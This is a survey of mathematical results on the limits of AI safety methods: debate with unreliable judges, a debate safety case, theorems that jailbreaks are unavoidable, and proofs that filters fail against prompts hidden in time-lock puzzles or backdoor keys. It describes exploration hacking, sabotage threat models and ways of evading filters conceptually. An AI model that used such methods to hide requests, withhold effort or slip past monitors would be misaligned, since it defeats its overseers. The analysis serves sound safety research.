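All of these judges were sometimes wrong. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much damage wrong verdicts can do. In its model, questions arrive one at a time. The debaters propose an answer, exchange arguments and see the judge's verdict, but they never see the true answer. They know what kinds of judge are possible and have to work out from the verdicts which one they face. For the main results, the two debaters cooperate.

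Let d be the greatest number of wrong answers that the best such deterministic learner can be forced to give when the judge is perfect. Lechner and colleagues prove that for every d there are learning problems in which k wrong verdicts from the judge force every learner to make on the order of dk mistakes.

The proof uses a single yes-or-no question, repeated in every debate, and 4d possible arguments. If the true answer is no, the judge always says no. If it is yes, exactly one argument convinces the judge, and the debaters do not know which. They can try two arguments per debate, so trying them all takes 2d debates. If they alternate between answering yes and no during the search, they give d wrong answers and then know the true one.

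Now suppose an adversary reverses the first k "yes" verdicts. The debaters have to try every argument k + 1 times before they can rule it out. As long as they have heard only "no", they cannot tell the two possibilities apart, and half of their answers are wrong on average. The proof shows that they give at least

dk − 1/4

wrong answers on average in the first 4dk debates. With d = 10 and k = 5, that is about 50 wrong answers in 200 debates. The judge is wrong at most 2.5% of the time, but the debaters are wrong about 25% of the time. With d = 100, a judge who is wrong 0.25% of the time can do the same damage.

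Lechner and colleagues also give a randomised strategy that makes at most 16dk mistakes on average. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answer after each attempt except in k corrupted rounds, the number of mistakes is only k plus a term that grows more slowly. The learner's error rate therefore approaches the rate of corrupted answers, whereas in debate it may stay far above the judge's error rate.

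The wrong verdicts need not be cleverly timed. In another example, a perfect judge's verdict matches the true answer three quarters of the time when the debaters choose their arguments at random, and they make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however long they continue. If a random third of the verdicts always favour the wrong answer, the right one appears in only

2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2

of all verdicts. The verdicts then contain no information, and the debaters are wrong half of the time.

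These are constructed worst cases. The DeepMind judge made many mistakes, and training still improved the model's mathematics. But the theorem means that a low error rate for the judge does not by itself guarantee a low error rate for the model it trains.

Lechner and colleagues also question whether the debaters should be opponents. In one example, opposing debaters can be wrong half the time indefinitely, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. The opponents' strategies are optimal in the worst case, but so are other strategies that would have learned the answer, so opposition here allows learning but does not ensure it.

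### A safety case for low-stakes work

Buhl and colleagues, writing for the UK AI Security Institute in 2025, set out what a developer would have to show before relying on a system trained by debate. Their safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting, has four main claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to the best possible strategies.
2. Debaters who play this way give wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
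3. That fraction stays small after deployment, because training continues.
4. The remaining errors cannot cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

The DeepMind experiment offers partial evidence for the first claim. When the team paired Alice and Bob from slightly different stages of training, Bob seemed to stop improving after about 25% of training and Alice after about 40%. This suggests that training had settled, though not necessarily on the best strategies. A model might deliberately avoid a winning argument so that training does not reinforce it, which researchers call exploration hacking. One test Buhl and colleagues propose is to keep training Bob while Alice stays fixed. If her reward does not fall much, she was probably not holding back. But they say nobody yet knows how to rule out exploration hacking reliably.

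The second claim assumes that obfuscated arguments do not win and that people's judgments are good enough. In the sketch, a model that simulates human judgment decides the debates, so both the people and the simulation have to be reliable. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out during training but worry about systematic ones. The examples from Lechner and colleagues are consistent with this, since the wrong verdicts all err in the same direction.

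For the fourth claim, Buhl and colleagues limit what the research system in their isolated data centre can do. It works for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. A separately trained checker debates the paper several times, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every time.

Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining error does as much damage as it can, then ask how many bad actions serious sabotage would take. If 0.1% of the 10,000 actions a system takes in a run are bad, that is about 10 bad actions. This makes sabotage that needs 50 coordinated actions very unlikely, but not sabotage that needs five. The calculation fails if separate runs can coordinate, because their errors would add up.

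The sketch covers only low-stakes settings, because retraining after a catastrophic error would be too late. Buhl and colleagues suggest that in riskier settings, developers could generate many candidate actions and put them through debate before the system takes any of them. They do not think this would be enough on its own, and they judge even the low-stakes argument not to be strong with current techniques.

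## The theorem that behaviour a model retains can be prompted

Alignment training has to withstand users who can write any prompt, with no opposing debater to point out their tricks. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) prove a mathematical version of Millière's argument that learning from the prompt makes language models vulnerable. They conclude that if alignment training makes a bad behaviour rare but does not remove it, some prompt can bring it back. The proof assumes that the model has a particular structure, which critics doubt real models have.

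### Two authors in one model

Wolf and colleagues give every sentence a score between −1 and 1 for some behaviour. For politeness, an insult might score −1 and a courteous reply 1. A model's score after a given prompt is the average score of the next sentence it would write. They then describe the model without a prompt as a mixture of two components:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊.

Here P is the probability the model gives to a piece of text, P₋ is an ill-behaved component and P₊ is a well-behaved one. It is as if, before writing anything, the model picked an abusive author with probability α or a courteous one with probability 1 − α, and that author then wrote the whole text.

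The theorem uses three more quantities:

- β measures how distinguishable the components are. In text by the abusive author, each new sentence is more probable under P₋ than under P₊, and the natural logarithm of the ratio averages more than β.
- γ is a negative number that limits how well the bad component can behave. Its score must be γ or lower after every possible prompt.
- ε is the margin of error. The attacker wants to bring the whole model's score below γ + ε.

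### How a prompt changes the odds

Someone who reads a page of insults will conclude that the abusive author wrote it and expect more insults. A mixture model does the same when it predicts the next sentence. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the bad component is writing become

α/(1 − α) × P₋(prompt)/P₊(prompt).

If α is one in a million and β is 1, each sentence typical of the bad component multiplies the odds in that component's favour by about e, or 2.7. After 14 such sentences the odds are slightly better than even, and after 20 they are about 485 to 1. The model then behaves almost exactly like its bad component, although its weights have not changed.

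To prove that a suitable prompt exists, Wolf and colleagues consider text drawn at random from the bad component. After n sentences, the logarithm of P₋(text)/P₊(text) is more than βn on average, so at least one text must reach that value. The attacker therefore needs a prompt of at most

(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences, rounded up. The logarithms are natural, and the log 4 is a safety margin from the proof. The table gives the length for ε = 0.01.

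| Weight of the bad component (α) | Sentences if β = 1 | Sentences if β = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 13 | 1 |
| One in a million | 20 | 1 |
| One in a million million | 34 | 2 |
| One in a million million million million | 62 | 4 |

Making the bad component a million times rarer almost eliminates bad behaviour under ordinary use, but the attacker's prompt needs only 14 more sentences when β is 1, and less than one more when β is 20. To raise the bound above 1,000 sentences with β = 1, a developer would have to reduce α to about 10^(−432).

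Other common defences also only lengthen the prompt the user needs. If the developer generates 1,000 answers and shows the user the best-behaved one, the bound grows by log 1,000, or about seven sentences when β is 1. If the developer starts every conversation with instructions to behave well, the bound grows roughly in proportion to the length of the instructions. The model's refusals help too, because a polite refusal is evidence for the courteous author, and the user has to write enough to outweigh it.

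The bound gives a prompt length that is long enough to elicit the behaviour, but shorter prompts may also work. Wolf and colleagues suggest that limiting prompt length could protect a model in theory, but a developer could rely on a limit only with a proof that no prompt within it works.

### Experiments on Llama 2

Wolf and colleagues tested their account on Llama 2 13B chat, a Meta model from 2023. Nobody can extract the components of a real model, so for each of two behaviours, agreeableness and anti-immigration views, they fine-tuned a copy to behave badly and used it in place of P₋. As the chat model's prompt included more text from the bad copy, its predictions converged on the copy's. Its behaviour deteriorated after about three sentences, although some responses still included attempts to avoid the bad behaviour. A standard aligning prompt delayed the change by about one sentence.

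They estimate that β is between 5 and 20 and log 1/α between 18 and 30, so α would lie between about one in 66 million and one in 10 trillion. The components become equally likely after (log 1/α)/β sentences, or about one to six sentences. The observed number, three, falls within this range, but the range is wide.

The experiments also use the chat model in two incompatible roles. To estimate β, Wolf and colleagues treated it as the good component, and its divergence from the bad copy stayed at about 20 or more per sentence. To demonstrate the attack, they treated it as the whole mixture, and the divergence fell towards zero. Both results can hold only if the experiments differed in some important way, such as how they presented the text. Wolf and colleagues describe their values as approximations, and it seems safer to conclude that the experiments show a few sentences can change a model's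 behaviour than that they measure α and β.

The estimated β was about five times larger for the chat model than for the same model before alignment training. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that this training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to distinguish, and therefore easier to prompt, though they leave this open. For example, if training cuts α from one in a thousand to one in a trillion but raises β from 1 to 5, the bound falls from 13 sentences to 7.

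### Are real models mixtures?

The proof depends mainly on the assumption that the model's distribution is a mixture of a good component and a bad one. Wolf and colleagues justify this split by noting that training text comes from many sources, some of them toxic. Any probability distribution can be split into two parts, but the theorem requires a bad component that stays bad after every prompt and stays distinguishable from the good one, which an arbitrary split does not guarantee.

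Suppose a model ignores its prompt and makes each sentence abusive with probability 1%, independently of the rest. No prompt can raise that probability. The model has no always-abusive component, because the probability of n abusive sentences in a row is 0.01^n, which falls below any fixed α as n grows. The claim in the paper's abstract that any behaviour with a finite probability can be triggered is therefore false without the mixture assumption.

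Real models respond to their prompts, but they may not write the whole text as one author. Suppose a model can change author between sentences, and it switches from the abusive author to the courteous one 90% of the time. If it rarely switches back, the next sentence is abusive with a probability of at most about 10%, however many insults come before it. If it switches from abusive to courteous only 10% of the time, the maximum is about 90%. The theorem doesn't hold for either model, but the second would still be easy to jailbreak.

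Recent experiments suggest that real models behave at least partly like mixtures. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) fits a Bayesian model to how language models take on a persona as examples of it accumulate in the prompt. The fitted model predicts when behaviour suddenly changes, including in jailbreaks that use many examples. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) uses a model's internal states to estimate the weight it gives each persona. As statements typical of one persona accumulated, the weight on that persona rose to an average of 0.96 out of 1. The paper cannot check whether the weights change exactly as Bayes' rule requires, because the weight a pretrained model initially gives each persona is unknown. Neither result shows that a model contains a component that stays bad after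 every prompt.

The components must also remain distinguishable as the prompt gets longer. If both components would continue a long argument in much the same way, each further sentence provides less evidence about which one is producing the text. Wolf and colleagues show that their definition can be relaxed to allow some decline in this evidence, but the rate of decline greatly affects how long the prompt must be. The next table gives the prompt length at which the total evidence reaches the level the theorem requires, using α = one in a million and ε = 0.01.

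| Evidence from the nth sentence | Sentences needed |
|---|---|
| 1 (no decline) | 20 |
| 1/√n | About 113 |
| 1/n | About 225 million |
| 1/n² | No length is enough |

In the last case the evidence totals at most about 1.6, so prompts drawn from the bad component can raise that component's odds only about fivefold. The Llama 2 estimates show no such decline, but they cover only short prompts and two behaviours.

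### If training removes the behaviour

When α is 0, log 1/α is infinite and the theorem no longer applies. A developer might try to reach this point, for example by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. Getting α to exactly 0 is hard, because language models normally give every possible word some positive probability. But a positive probability for every sentence does not by itself mean the model has a bad component, as in the example of the model that ignores its prompt.

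The theorem also concerns a model's inclinations, not its knowledge. A prompt can shift weight to a component that complies with requests for help with a weapon, but if no component has the information needed to build one, the answers will be useless.

Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, call an alignment method support-preserving if every output that was possible before training remains possible afterwards. They argue that many common methods are support-preserving because they change how likely outputs are without changing what the model can represent. Such reweighting cannot reduce a positive probability to zero. When they added filters to a range of models and gave the filters more computation, the rate of harmful outputs fell, then levelled off above zero. They identified harmful outputs by keywords, which may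 flag some harmless answers, so part of the remaining rate may be measurement error. They suggest that eliminating the remaining harmful outputs may require changing what a model can represent or how it reasons.

In practice, a developer may care only about behaviour above some level of harm. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves separate limits on programs that rewrite prompts before they reach a model. These limits also require the model to have an unsafe region, meaning prompts that score above a chosen threshold for unsafe behaviour. OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini never scored above 0.50 on a map of prompts that varied in how indirect they were and how much authority their writer claimed. The theorems therefore do not apply at a threshold of 0.50, but they could at 0.40, or if a prompt outside the map scored above 0.50.

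### A second theorem from different assumptions

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, reach a similar conclusion without treating the model as a mixture of good and bad components. They split a prompt into a concept, such as a tutorial on making a cake, and a query, the wording that asks for it. They assume that the concept determines which answers are possible, while the query changes only how likely each one is. Rewording a prompt can therefore make a harmful answer more likely only if the concept already allows that answer.

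Their first theorem shows that, before alignment training, a model that imitates its training data well also imitates the harmful part, provided that part is not too small. For example, if the model's average error over all prompts is at most 1%, and a tenth of prompts contain a harmful concept, its average error on those prompts is at most 10%.

The second theorem, titled "Jailbreak is unavoidable", covers models after alignment training. It counts a model as jailbroken if harmful answers have a total probability of at least some threshold p. The attacker can reword the request to move the model's answer probabilities a limited distance towards that threshold. The theorem then gives a lower bound on the probability that the attacker can find a jailbreak:

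1 − c(1 − Φ(a)).

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The number a grows with the attacker's reach and with the share of possible answers that are harmful. The number c measures how heavily training concentrates models in the region the attacker cannot reach, relative to an even spread over all possible answer probabilities. The randomness comes from which model training produces, not from repeated attempts against one model.

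Suppose there are 101 possible answers, 51 of them harmful, p is 1/2 and the attacker's reach is 0.1. The approximate formula for a then gives 1, and Φ(1) is about 0.84. If training spreads models evenly, so that c = 1, the attacker succeeds with probability at least 84%. If c = 5, the guarantee falls to 21%, and if c is above about 6.3, there is no guarantee. Training that confined every model to a hundredth of the space, all of it beyond the attacker's reach, would make c at least 100. Jailbreaks are therefore unavoidable only if training has not concentrated models heavily enough in very safe regions, and alignment training tries to concentrate them there. Su and colleagues state this condition but doubt that training can concentrate models enough, because the possible harmful answers far outnumber any safe ones that people could write.

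They also assume that the attacker can move the answer probabilities by a given amount, whereas Wolf and colleagues derive the attacker's power from Bayesian updating. But their framework covers longer answers, while Wolf and colleagues' covers only the next sentence. The two theorems support each other somewhat because their conclusions are similar, but both require harmful answers to remain possible, so they could both fail for the same reason.

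A longer version of *Mission Impossible* uses the analysis to change the alignment training objective so that safe responses become more likely, without requiring more computation. The modified method did better than ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback on two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, without lowering the model's score on a test of general ability. Training may therefore make jailbreaks rarer even if it can't rule them out.

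### Whether this proves that jailbreaks cannot be fixed

A commenter on the forum post *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* cited Wolf and colleagues as "solid mathematical proof that jailbreaking cannot be fixed". They later reread the paper and withdrew the claim that a prompt can make any behaviour almost certain. The theorem shows that a prompt can bring the model's score close to γ, the limit for its bad component. If that component insults people in 60% of its sentences and is courteous in the rest, its score is −0.2, and the theorem does not guarantee a prompt that produces insults more than about 60% of the time.

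Another reader objected that defence can be feasible even if adversarial inputs exist. Every password is an input that defeats a lock, but the lock is secure because finding the password takes too long. This is a fair reply to the claim that the theorem makes defence hopeless, since the main result establishes only that a prompt exists. But Wolf and colleagues also prove, under an extra assumption about how much the evidence varies, that most sufficiently long texts drawn from the bad component will work. With their Llama 2 estimates, nine in ten such texts of more than five sentences would bring the score within 0.01 of γ. So unlike passwords, which are rare among all strings, working prompts are common among texts of the right kind. An attacker with only black-box access cannot draw text from the component directly and must imitate it, which is easy for rudeness but may be much harder for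 specialised technical misconduct.

A defence can also come with a guarantee against a narrower class of attacks. SmoothLLM runs a model on several randomly altered copies of a prompt and follows the majority of the responses. Its original guarantee assumed that an attack always fails once enough characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) replaces this with the weaker assumption that the attack then fails with high probability. The weaker assumption is plausible for attacks that depend on an exact string of characters. It is less plausible for the prompts in Wolf and colleagues' proof, because a few typing errors barely change the meaning of a page of insults.

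Wolf and colleagues assume that after training, only the prompt can change the model's behaviour. They recommend methods that do not fit this assumption, such as adjusting the model's internal activity while it writes. Their theorem neither shows that these methods work nor rules them out, and it doesn't cover input filters.

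## Filters weaker than the model they guard

A developer who cannot train a bad behaviour out of a model can try to filter out the prompts that trigger it. According to Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes*, filters are popular because they cost much less than retraining and developers can add them after someone finds a jailbreak. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves the theorem, given in the MIT lecture notes, that filters much faster than the model they guard cannot protect every model. It also proves versions for more powerful filters and for filters that read the model's answers.

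### An untrusted model and a cheap filter

The theorems concern a model that outsiders cannot inspect and that gives harmful answers to some prompts. A designer may query the model freely while training the filter, but the finished filter has no access to the model's weights. The filter must let through nearly all prompts from an innocent user, whom the theory represents as a program that writes ordinary prompts.

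The theorems apply only when the innocent prompts are varied enough, as measured by their entropy. If users only ever asked the same 100 questions, a filter could accept those and reject everything else. A random choice among 100 questions has an entropy of only 6.6 bits, which is too little to disguise a harmful request. The theorems therefore cover an open-ended chatbot but not a service that offers a fixed menu of requests.

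Most filters today use much less computation than the model they guard. In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, the conference version of the paper, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) point out that the largest of Meta's Llama Guard filters has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models.

Gluch and colleagues argue that if a filter could match the model, the developer could use the filter instead of the untrusted model. They treat computing time as a measure of ability. But a filter could use as much computation as the model and still be unable to write software, so a developer might have good reason to run both.

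### Time-lock puzzles

A time-lock puzzle hides a message so that reading it takes a set amount of computing time, though anyone can make the puzzle quickly. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed the best-known version in 1996. To solve it, a computer repeatedly squares a number, each time keeping only the remainder after division by n, the product of two secret primes.

Suppose n is 77 and the puzzle is to start from 2 and square ten times. The results are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. Someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can skip most of this work. Adding (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 to the exponent of a power of 2 does not change its remainder, so they can replace the exponent 2^10 = 1,024 by its own remainder after division by 60:

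2^1,024 mod 77 = 2^4 mod 77 = 16.

The shortcut saves little work here, but a great deal when n has 2,048 binary digits and the puzzle requires a trillion squarings. The puzzle's maker knows the primes and needs only a few thousand multiplications. Everyone else has to do the squarings one after another, because each starts from the result of the last, so extra computers do not help.

Nobody has proved that there is no faster way, but cryptographers have not found one in decades of work on the problem. A large quantum computer could break the 1996 puzzle. According to the 2026 version of the paper, other time-lock puzzles would also work with a standard extra assumption, and cryptographers believe some of these resist quantum computers.

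In the theorem, a user hides a harmful request in a puzzle and hides the puzzle in a prompt that looks ordinary. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle and answer the request, but the filter does not. The filter also cannot block every prompt that contains a puzzle, because no program limited to the filter's running time can distinguish these prompts from innocent ones.

A model's advantage over its filter here depends on how many sequential steps it can take. Parameter count is an imperfect guide to this, since a larger model may do more work in parallel without taking more steps. A model that reasons at length before answering, guarded by a filter that reads the prompt only once, is a better example of the advantage the theorem requires.

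### Input filters

The main theorem begins with any model M and any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts G. It then constructs an altered model M′ and a source of harmful prompts G′ with three properties:

- M′ answers a prompt from G′ almost exactly as M would answer the harmful request hidden in it.
- M′ gives the same answers as M to nearly all innocent prompts.
- No filter that takes substantially fewer than t^ε steps can distinguish prompts from G′ from innocent ones, except with a small advantage.

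Here t is roughly the number of steps the model takes to produce each token (a word or part of a word), and ε is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles are secure. With F for the filter, the order of the quantifiers is

∀M, G ∃M′, G′ ∀F.

One pair therefore defeats every sufficiently fast filter, so a developer guarding M′ gains nothing by replacing one such filter with another.

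The advantage in the third property is the difference between how often the filter rejects harmful prompts and how often it rejects innocent ones. If this difference is at most 0.1 percentage points, a filter that rejects 1% of innocent prompts rejects at most 1.1% of harmful ones. To reject half of the harmful prompts, a filter would have to reject at least 49.9% of the innocent ones.

The theorem doesn't specify how much weaker than the model a filter has to be before it fails. If the model takes a trillion steps and ε is 0.9, t^ε is about 63 billion, or about one sixteenth of the model's steps. If ε is 0.5, t^ε is only a million, and the theorem covers only filters more than a million times faster than the model. Because the theorem guarantees only that some suitable ε exists, a developer can't use it to determine whether a filter that takes a tenth as many steps as the model is too weak.

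A separate theorem also covers filters slower than the model, by letting M′ share a secret key with the malicious user. For every M and G, there are then an M′ and a G′ whose prompts no polynomial-time filter can distinguish from innocent ones. The proof assumes only that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, which is a weaker assumption than the existence of time-lock puzzles. In another variant, the model has a public key that the filter's designer may also know, and the proof assumes secure public-key encryption.

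The shared key works like a backdoor. Someone who had tampered with the model could use it despite any practical input filter. Ball and colleagues accept that such cooperation between a model and its users may be uncommon today. The main theorem does not require the model and its users to share a secret. The model has to contain the hidden behaviour, but any user who knows the method can trigger it.

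### Output filters

An output filter reads the model's answer, so it has more information than an input filter. If M′ replies to a hidden request with plain instructions for a weapon, the output filter can block the reply even though the input filter let the prompt through. The theorem about output filters therefore concerns harm that is hard to recognise, such as Ball and colleagues' example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients.

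This theorem measures harm with a function H that scores every output. Neither the model nor the filter has access to H while the system is in use. For every model M and every such H, there is an altered model M′ and an altered measure H′ that agrees with H on nearly all of M's outputs. H′ rates the outputs of M′ as harmful, but no polynomial-time filter can distinguish them from the outputs of M. This holds even if the filter reads both the prompt and the answer and uses more computation than the model. The proof again assumes secure time-lock puzzles.

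The theorem can allow such powerful filters because H′ may take far more computation than the filter has available. Ball and colleagues interpret H′ as the environment, which reveals how harmful an answer was when somebody acts on it. But the theorem constructs the measure of harm as well as the model, so it does not show that any familiar kind of harm is this hard to recognise.

A weaker version of the argument is easier to relate to misuse. With an easier puzzle, the recipient of an answer can spend more computing time than the filter and unlock ordinary harmful instructions hidden in it. This works only if the filter is weaker than the recipient. With the hardest puzzles, the argument holds even if the filter is much more powerful, but no recipient could unlock the answer either. Other arguments against output filters rely on undecidability, whereas this one needs only a limit on computing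 time.

Ball and colleagues also consider filters that rewrite prompts. Their proof assumes that a watermark, a hidden signal in a text, can survive every edit the filter is allowed to make. If the model and the user share the watermark's key, M′ can recognise the signal after the rewriting and respond harmfully. A filter with no limits on its edits could erase the signal, but it might also change what innocent users asked for.

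### Whether judgment can be separated from intelligence

Ball and colleagues concluded in 2025 that an aligned system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment, meaning that nobody can make a powerful, untrusted model safe just by filtering its inputs and outputs. In the 2026 version, they dropped that phrase from the title but concluded that investment in safety must at least match investment in capability.

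The theorems construct models that defeat the filters, but they do not show that any model in use is one of these. Quanta Magazine's claim that AI protections will always have holes therefore goes further than what the theorems prove.

Ball and colleagues reply that an outside body unable to inspect a model needs a filter that works whatever the model contains. This gives a regulator good reason not to rely on filters alone when a company keeps its model secret. The argument is weaker for a developer who controls the training and wants to protect one model, although even developers understand little of what their models have learned.

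Testing might also help. Since the main theorem involves no secret, an auditor who knew the method could write prompts of the same kind and discover that M′ answers them. The filter still could not block such prompts, but the developer could withdraw the model. If the model and the malicious user shared a secret key, the auditor could not write the prompts.

Ball and colleagues admit that the models in their proofs are contrived, but reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often seemed artificial until somebody exploited them. Their example is the 2016 attack on Ethereum, a blockchain that runs programs called smart contracts. Attackers stole more than $60 million through a flaw that people had regarded as a theoretical edge case. This is a reason to take contrived weaknesses seriously, but we can't infer from a memorable case how many such weaknesses never mattered in practice.

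Within months of the 2025 paper, Jaiden Fairoze and co-workers used a much simpler attack inspired by it to get harmful answers from several commercial chatbots. Fairoze told Quanta Magazine that they "didn't really use any actual cryptography". Their success shows that the difference in computing power between filters and models matters in practice, though a stronger filter might stop this simpler attack.

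The demand for equal resources goes beyond what the proofs show in two ways. The theorems concern the computation a filter can do on a prompt, not a company's spending on safety research. They also do not prove that a filter with as much computing time as the model would succeed. Gluch and colleagues note that even an equally powerful filter might be vulnerable to attacks designed for it.

The theorems cover only filters outside the model, so a developer could instead monitor the model's internal activity. Once the model has solved a puzzle, the harmful request has to be present in some form in that activity, and a monitor that could read it there would not need to solve the puzzle itself. Ball and colleagues therefore recommend that government auditors have access to models' weights. They do not prove that such access would be enough, and the internal activity of large models is still hard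 to interpret.

### The defense trilemma

*The Defense Trilemma*, published in April 2026, reaches a different impossibility result without any limit on computing power. It concerns a wrapper, a program that rewrites each prompt before the model receives it. Let f(x) be the model's score for unsafe behaviour on prompt x, and let D(x) be the rewritten prompt. A score below a threshold τ counts as safe. The theorem considers three properties a developer might want:

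- Continuity: small changes to a prompt lead to small changes in the rewritten prompt.
- Preservation of ordinary use: D(x) = x for every safe prompt.
- Completeness: f(D(x)) is below τ for every prompt.

No wrapper can have all three if the score is also continuous, the model has both safe prompts and prompts that score above τ, and the space of prompts is connected, meaning it does not fall into separate pieces.

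Suppose that every prompt is a number between 0 and 1, its score is the number itself and the threshold τ is 0.5. To preserve ordinary use, the wrapper must leave every prompt below 0.5 unchanged, including 0.49 and 0.4999. Because the wrapper is continuous, it must rewrite 0.5 to something arbitrarily close to these unchanged prompts as they approach 0.5, which is only possible if it leaves 0.5 unchanged too. The model therefore receives a prompt whose score is not below the threshold.

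The general proof uses the same idea. The set of prompts that a continuous wrapper leaves unchanged includes its own boundary. This set contains every safe prompt, so it also contains the prompts on the boundary of the safe region.

A wrapper can easily have any two of the three properties. One that leaves every prompt unchanged is continuous and preserves ordinary use. One that turns every prompt into 0 is continuous and complete, but does not preserve ordinary use. One that leaves prompts below 0.5 unchanged and turns the rest into 0 is complete and preserves ordinary use, but its output jumps at 0.5.

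The failure that the theorem guarantees may be very small. For example, a wrapper could leave prompts up to 0.5 unchanged and replace every higher prompt x with 1 − x, so that 0.6 becomes 0.4 and 1 becomes 0. This wrapper is continuous and makes every prompt above 0.5 safe, so it fails only at 0.5.

A stronger result shows that the wrapper cannot greatly improve prompts close to such a point. Let z be a boundary prompt that the wrapper leaves unchanged. If the score changes by at most L per unit of distance, and the wrapper increases distances by a factor of at most K, then

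f(D(x)) ≥ τ − LK × (the distance from x to z).

In the example, L and K are both 1, so the wrapper cannot lower the score of 0.51 below 0.49. The rewritten prompt barely counts as safe. A larger K would allow a bigger improvement, but the wrapper would treat similar prompts more differently.

The paper's strongest result is that a whole region of prompts can stay above the threshold. This requires the score to rise from the boundary faster than ℓ(K + 1), where ℓ is the largest change in score per unit of distance that the wrapper moves a prompt. The condition can hold only if the wrapper moves prompts in directions that do little to make them safer. In the one-dimensional example, the condition never holds if the wrapper changes any prompt.

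The paper tested this result on a map of prompts for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The map had 82 cells with measured scores, 66 of them unsafe. One wrapper moved prompts almost at right angles to the direction in which the scores fell fastest. The theorem predicted that three cells would remain unsafe, and all three did, but so did 65 others.

Discontinuous wrappers did much better on the same map. One that could move a prompt by up to three cells left 29 cells unsafe, and one that could move it by up to eight left none. This suggests that giving up continuity can make a large difference, but the tests moved points on a map and did not rewrite real requests, so they do not show that users would still have received useful answers.

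### Whether text is continuous

The paper's proofs have passed a computer check in Lean, so the main question is whether their assumptions hold for real prompts. Continuity seems a poor assumption for text. "How do I stop a fire in a warehouse?" and "How do I start a fire in a warehouse?" differ by one word, yet a good defence should treat them very differently.

Written prompts are also separate strings of characters, with nothing halfway between them, so they do not form a connected space. The paper responds that any finite set of measured scores can be extended to a continuous function on a connected space. This is true, but the guaranteed failure may be at a point that no user can type. If the only prompts near the threshold in the one-dimensional example were 0.45 and 0.55, the wrapper that replaces x with 1 − x would turn 0.55 into 0.45, and its failure at 0.5 would affect no prompt.

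The assumption is more plausible for a defence that adjusts the lists of numbers into which a language model converts words, because those numbers can change gradually. It does not fit a filter that either blocks a prompt or lets it through, because there is no intermediate decision. According to the paper, its theorems do not cover such filters, output filters or alignment training.

The paper also proves a version for finite sets of prompts, which does not assume continuity. If a wrapper preserves ordinary use and makes every prompt safe, it must turn at least two different prompts into the same one, because it turns an unsafe prompt u into some safe prompt v and leaves v unchanged.

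The wrapper is working as intended when it replaces a dangerous request with a harmless one, but the model then has no way to distinguish users who made the dangerous request from those who made the harmless one. A developer who wants to detect attackers therefore has to examine prompts before the wrapper changes them.

Even where the continuous theorem applies, a developer can make the guaranteed failure harmless by setting the threshold below the score where real harm begins. If real harm begins at 0.6 and the wrapper uses a threshold of 0.5, the prompt that gets through at 0.5 does no damage. However, the wrapper may then rewrite users' harmless prompts that score between 0.5 and 0.6.

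## Arguments from Gödel and the halting problem

Ball and colleagues' main theorem depends on how much computing time a filter has. Other arguments apply even to a checker with unlimited time. They build on work from the 1930s by Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing, who showed that no fixed set of rules and no program can answer every question. Several authors have since argued that, for the same reason, no set of safeguards can be complete.

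### What no program can predict

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Turing proved that no program can do this correctly for every program. Suppose a program D could. Someone could then write a program G that runs D on G's own code, then stops if D predicts that G will run forever and runs forever if D predicts that G will stop. D would be wrong about G, so D cannot exist.

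The same limit applies to forbidden actions. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, imagines an AI assistant that submits programs to a gatekeeper, which must ensure that none of them ever opens a safe. Suppose the assistant takes a program M that has nothing to do with the safe and adds a final instruction to open the safe. The new program opens the safe exactly when M stops, so a gatekeeper that could judge every such program would solve the halting problem. Rice's theorem extends this to any property of what programs compute, unless all programs have the property or none do.

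One of Pérez-Acle's examples is a program that searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. Running the program for a million steps reveals nothing wrong, but it is harmless only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have been unable to prove or disprove for centuries.

A gatekeeper can confirm a violation by running a program until it opens the safe, but can't confirm by waiting that the safe will stay shut. It is harder still to check that a program eventually answers every customer. The gatekeeper can confirm neither that the program does so, because the next customer may get no answer, nor that it fails, because an answer that hasn't arrived may only be slow.

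These are worst-case results. Pérez-Acle's simulations of 2.2 million random programs suggest that the obstacle rarely matters unless someone designs a program to exploit it, as an adversary would.

### From programs to chatbots

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, apply the same mathematics to language models. They assume that the model can produce any finite text. A program can then block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if some algorithm can decide which outputs the policy forbids. Such an algorithm exists for a ban on certain phrases, but not for a ban on code that would ever do something harmful or a ban on false statements that covers all of arithmetic.

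If no such algorithm exists, every filter is wrong about infinitely many outputs, but it need not be wrong often. In principle, a lookup table could correctly classify every text of up to a billion characters, leaving errors only in longer texts that no user would ever see. Amer and colleagues stress that their theorem implies no minimum error rate. The theorem also does not guarantee that harmful outputs get through, since all of a filter's errors can be harmless outputs that it blocks.

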